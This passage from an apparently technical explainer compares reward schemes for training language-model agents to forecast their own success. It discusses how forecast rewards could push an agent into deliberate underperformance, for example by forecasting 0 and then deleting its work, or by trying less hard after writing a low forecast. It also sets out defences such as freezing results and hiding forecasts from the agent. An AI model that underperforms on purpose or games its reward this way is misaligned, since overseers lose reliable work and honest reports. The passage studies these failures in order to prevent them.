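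Ma and colleagues' forecast reward is the absolute-gap proposal that Tan and colleagues criticized as improper. Its target is halfway between the attempt's outcome and the group's success rate. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time and can't tell when, the target is about 0.65 after a success and 0.15 after a failure. Under an absolute gap, the best forecast is the more common target, which is 0.15 instead of the true 0.3. At a true rate of 70%, the best forecast is 0.85. Separation still protects task success under this rule, and a Brier penalty on the same text would correct the forecasts.

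### A separate forecaster

The most thorough separation uses a second model. Damani's group trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the success-only model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, the classifier's calibration error was 0.07, and accuracy stayed at 63.0% because the original model was unchanged. On mathematics, its calibration error was 0.10, the same as for the combined reward, and it ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67). After training on mathematics, it did worse than the combined reward on unfamiliar subjects, with a calibration error of 0.33 against 0.25.

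The drawback is having to train and run two large models. Smaller forecasters performed worse: the linear readout ranked answers only slightly better than chance, and a small network that Ma and colleagues trained on word probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.271. A compromise is to have the agent write down what it is unsure about for the forecaster to read. Damani and colleagues found that such notes helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did as well without them.

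### Can the incentive come back?

If one model does both the work and the forecasting, training the forecasts can change the answers, because both use the same weights. Pavlenko and colleagues found this effect in two training runs that differed only in how they judged the forecast text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy was 82.4% when the training compared forecasts across the whole group and 89.1% when it compared them within each outcome. Ma and colleagues also saw accuracy fall, from 60.8% to 56.3%, when they trained calibration off-policy, meaning on outputs that the current model hadn't produced.

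These side effects differ from an incentive to fail. Training doesn't favour answers for being easier to forecast, and a success reward that stays active can counteract the harm. If the incentive had returned, it should appear first on the hardest tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Ma's separately trained model solved 41.6% of problems, close to the success-only model's 42.5%, while the model trained on the combined reward solved 32.8%. That is reassuring, though a direct test would be to check for individual problems that only the success-only model still solves.

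An agent with tools can also get around the separation if it can still edit its files while it writes the forecast. It could forecast 0 and then delete its work, and the forecast reward would reinforce the deletion. To prevent this, the developer has to freeze the result before the forecast begins.

Early forecasts are harder to protect, because the agent reads its own forecast before it does the work. A model might succeed half the time after writing "50%" but only a tenth of the time after writing "10%", because it tries less hard after a low forecast. The average Brier penalty is 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so the forecast reward trains the forecast text toward 10%. The success reward trains the work to succeed after either forecast, which should weaken the forecast's effect on success, but it does not train the forecast text away from 10%.

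Hiding the forecast from the agent doing the task prevents the forecast from affecting its work. The developer can ask a copy of the agent for a forecast, record it, and let the original carry on without seeing it. The same method works at every step of a long task and requires one short extra output each time. Any plan that the agent will later read must count as part of the work, because if the forecast reward also trained the plan, it could favour plans that reliably fail.

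### The options compared

The figures in this table come from different models and tasks, so they show what each study found and don't rank the methods.

| Option | Protection of success | Forecast quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, w = 1 | Success never earns less than failure, but they tie after a forecast of 0; accuracy fell by about 1 point for Damani and colleagues and by up to 21 in *The Confidence Dichotomy* | Truth is the best forecast; error 0.03 on HotpotQA | None |
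| Brier with w below 1, or margin-separated with equal coefficients | Every success earns more than every failure; the agent may still trade up to w/4 of its success rate for predictability | Truth is the best forecast, with a weaker incentive; error 0.11 to 0.37 | None |
| Margin-separated, unequal coefficients | Every success earns more than every failure | Distorted, but correctable | None |
| Penalty capped at 1, w above 1 | Trying and failing tie on hard tasks | Only 0 or 1 outside a middle range | None |
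| Added score smaller than the best action's lead | Complete | Truthful for the action taken; very weak incentive if the lead is small | The developer must know the lead |
| Forecast reward only after success | Complete | None: the agent always says 1 | None |
| Forecast text trained after the task | No incentive to fail; accuracy 62.0% against 63.0% | Error 0.08, but poor ranking | A second stage of training |
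| Separate credit during training | No incentive to fail if the result is frozen first; side effects through shared weights | Error 0.03 to 0.13 on most mathematics tests | Clear boundaries in the output, and a hidden copy for early forecasts |
| Separate forecaster | Complete, if the agent never sees the forecasts | Error 0.07 to 0.10 on familiar tasks | A second model to train and run |
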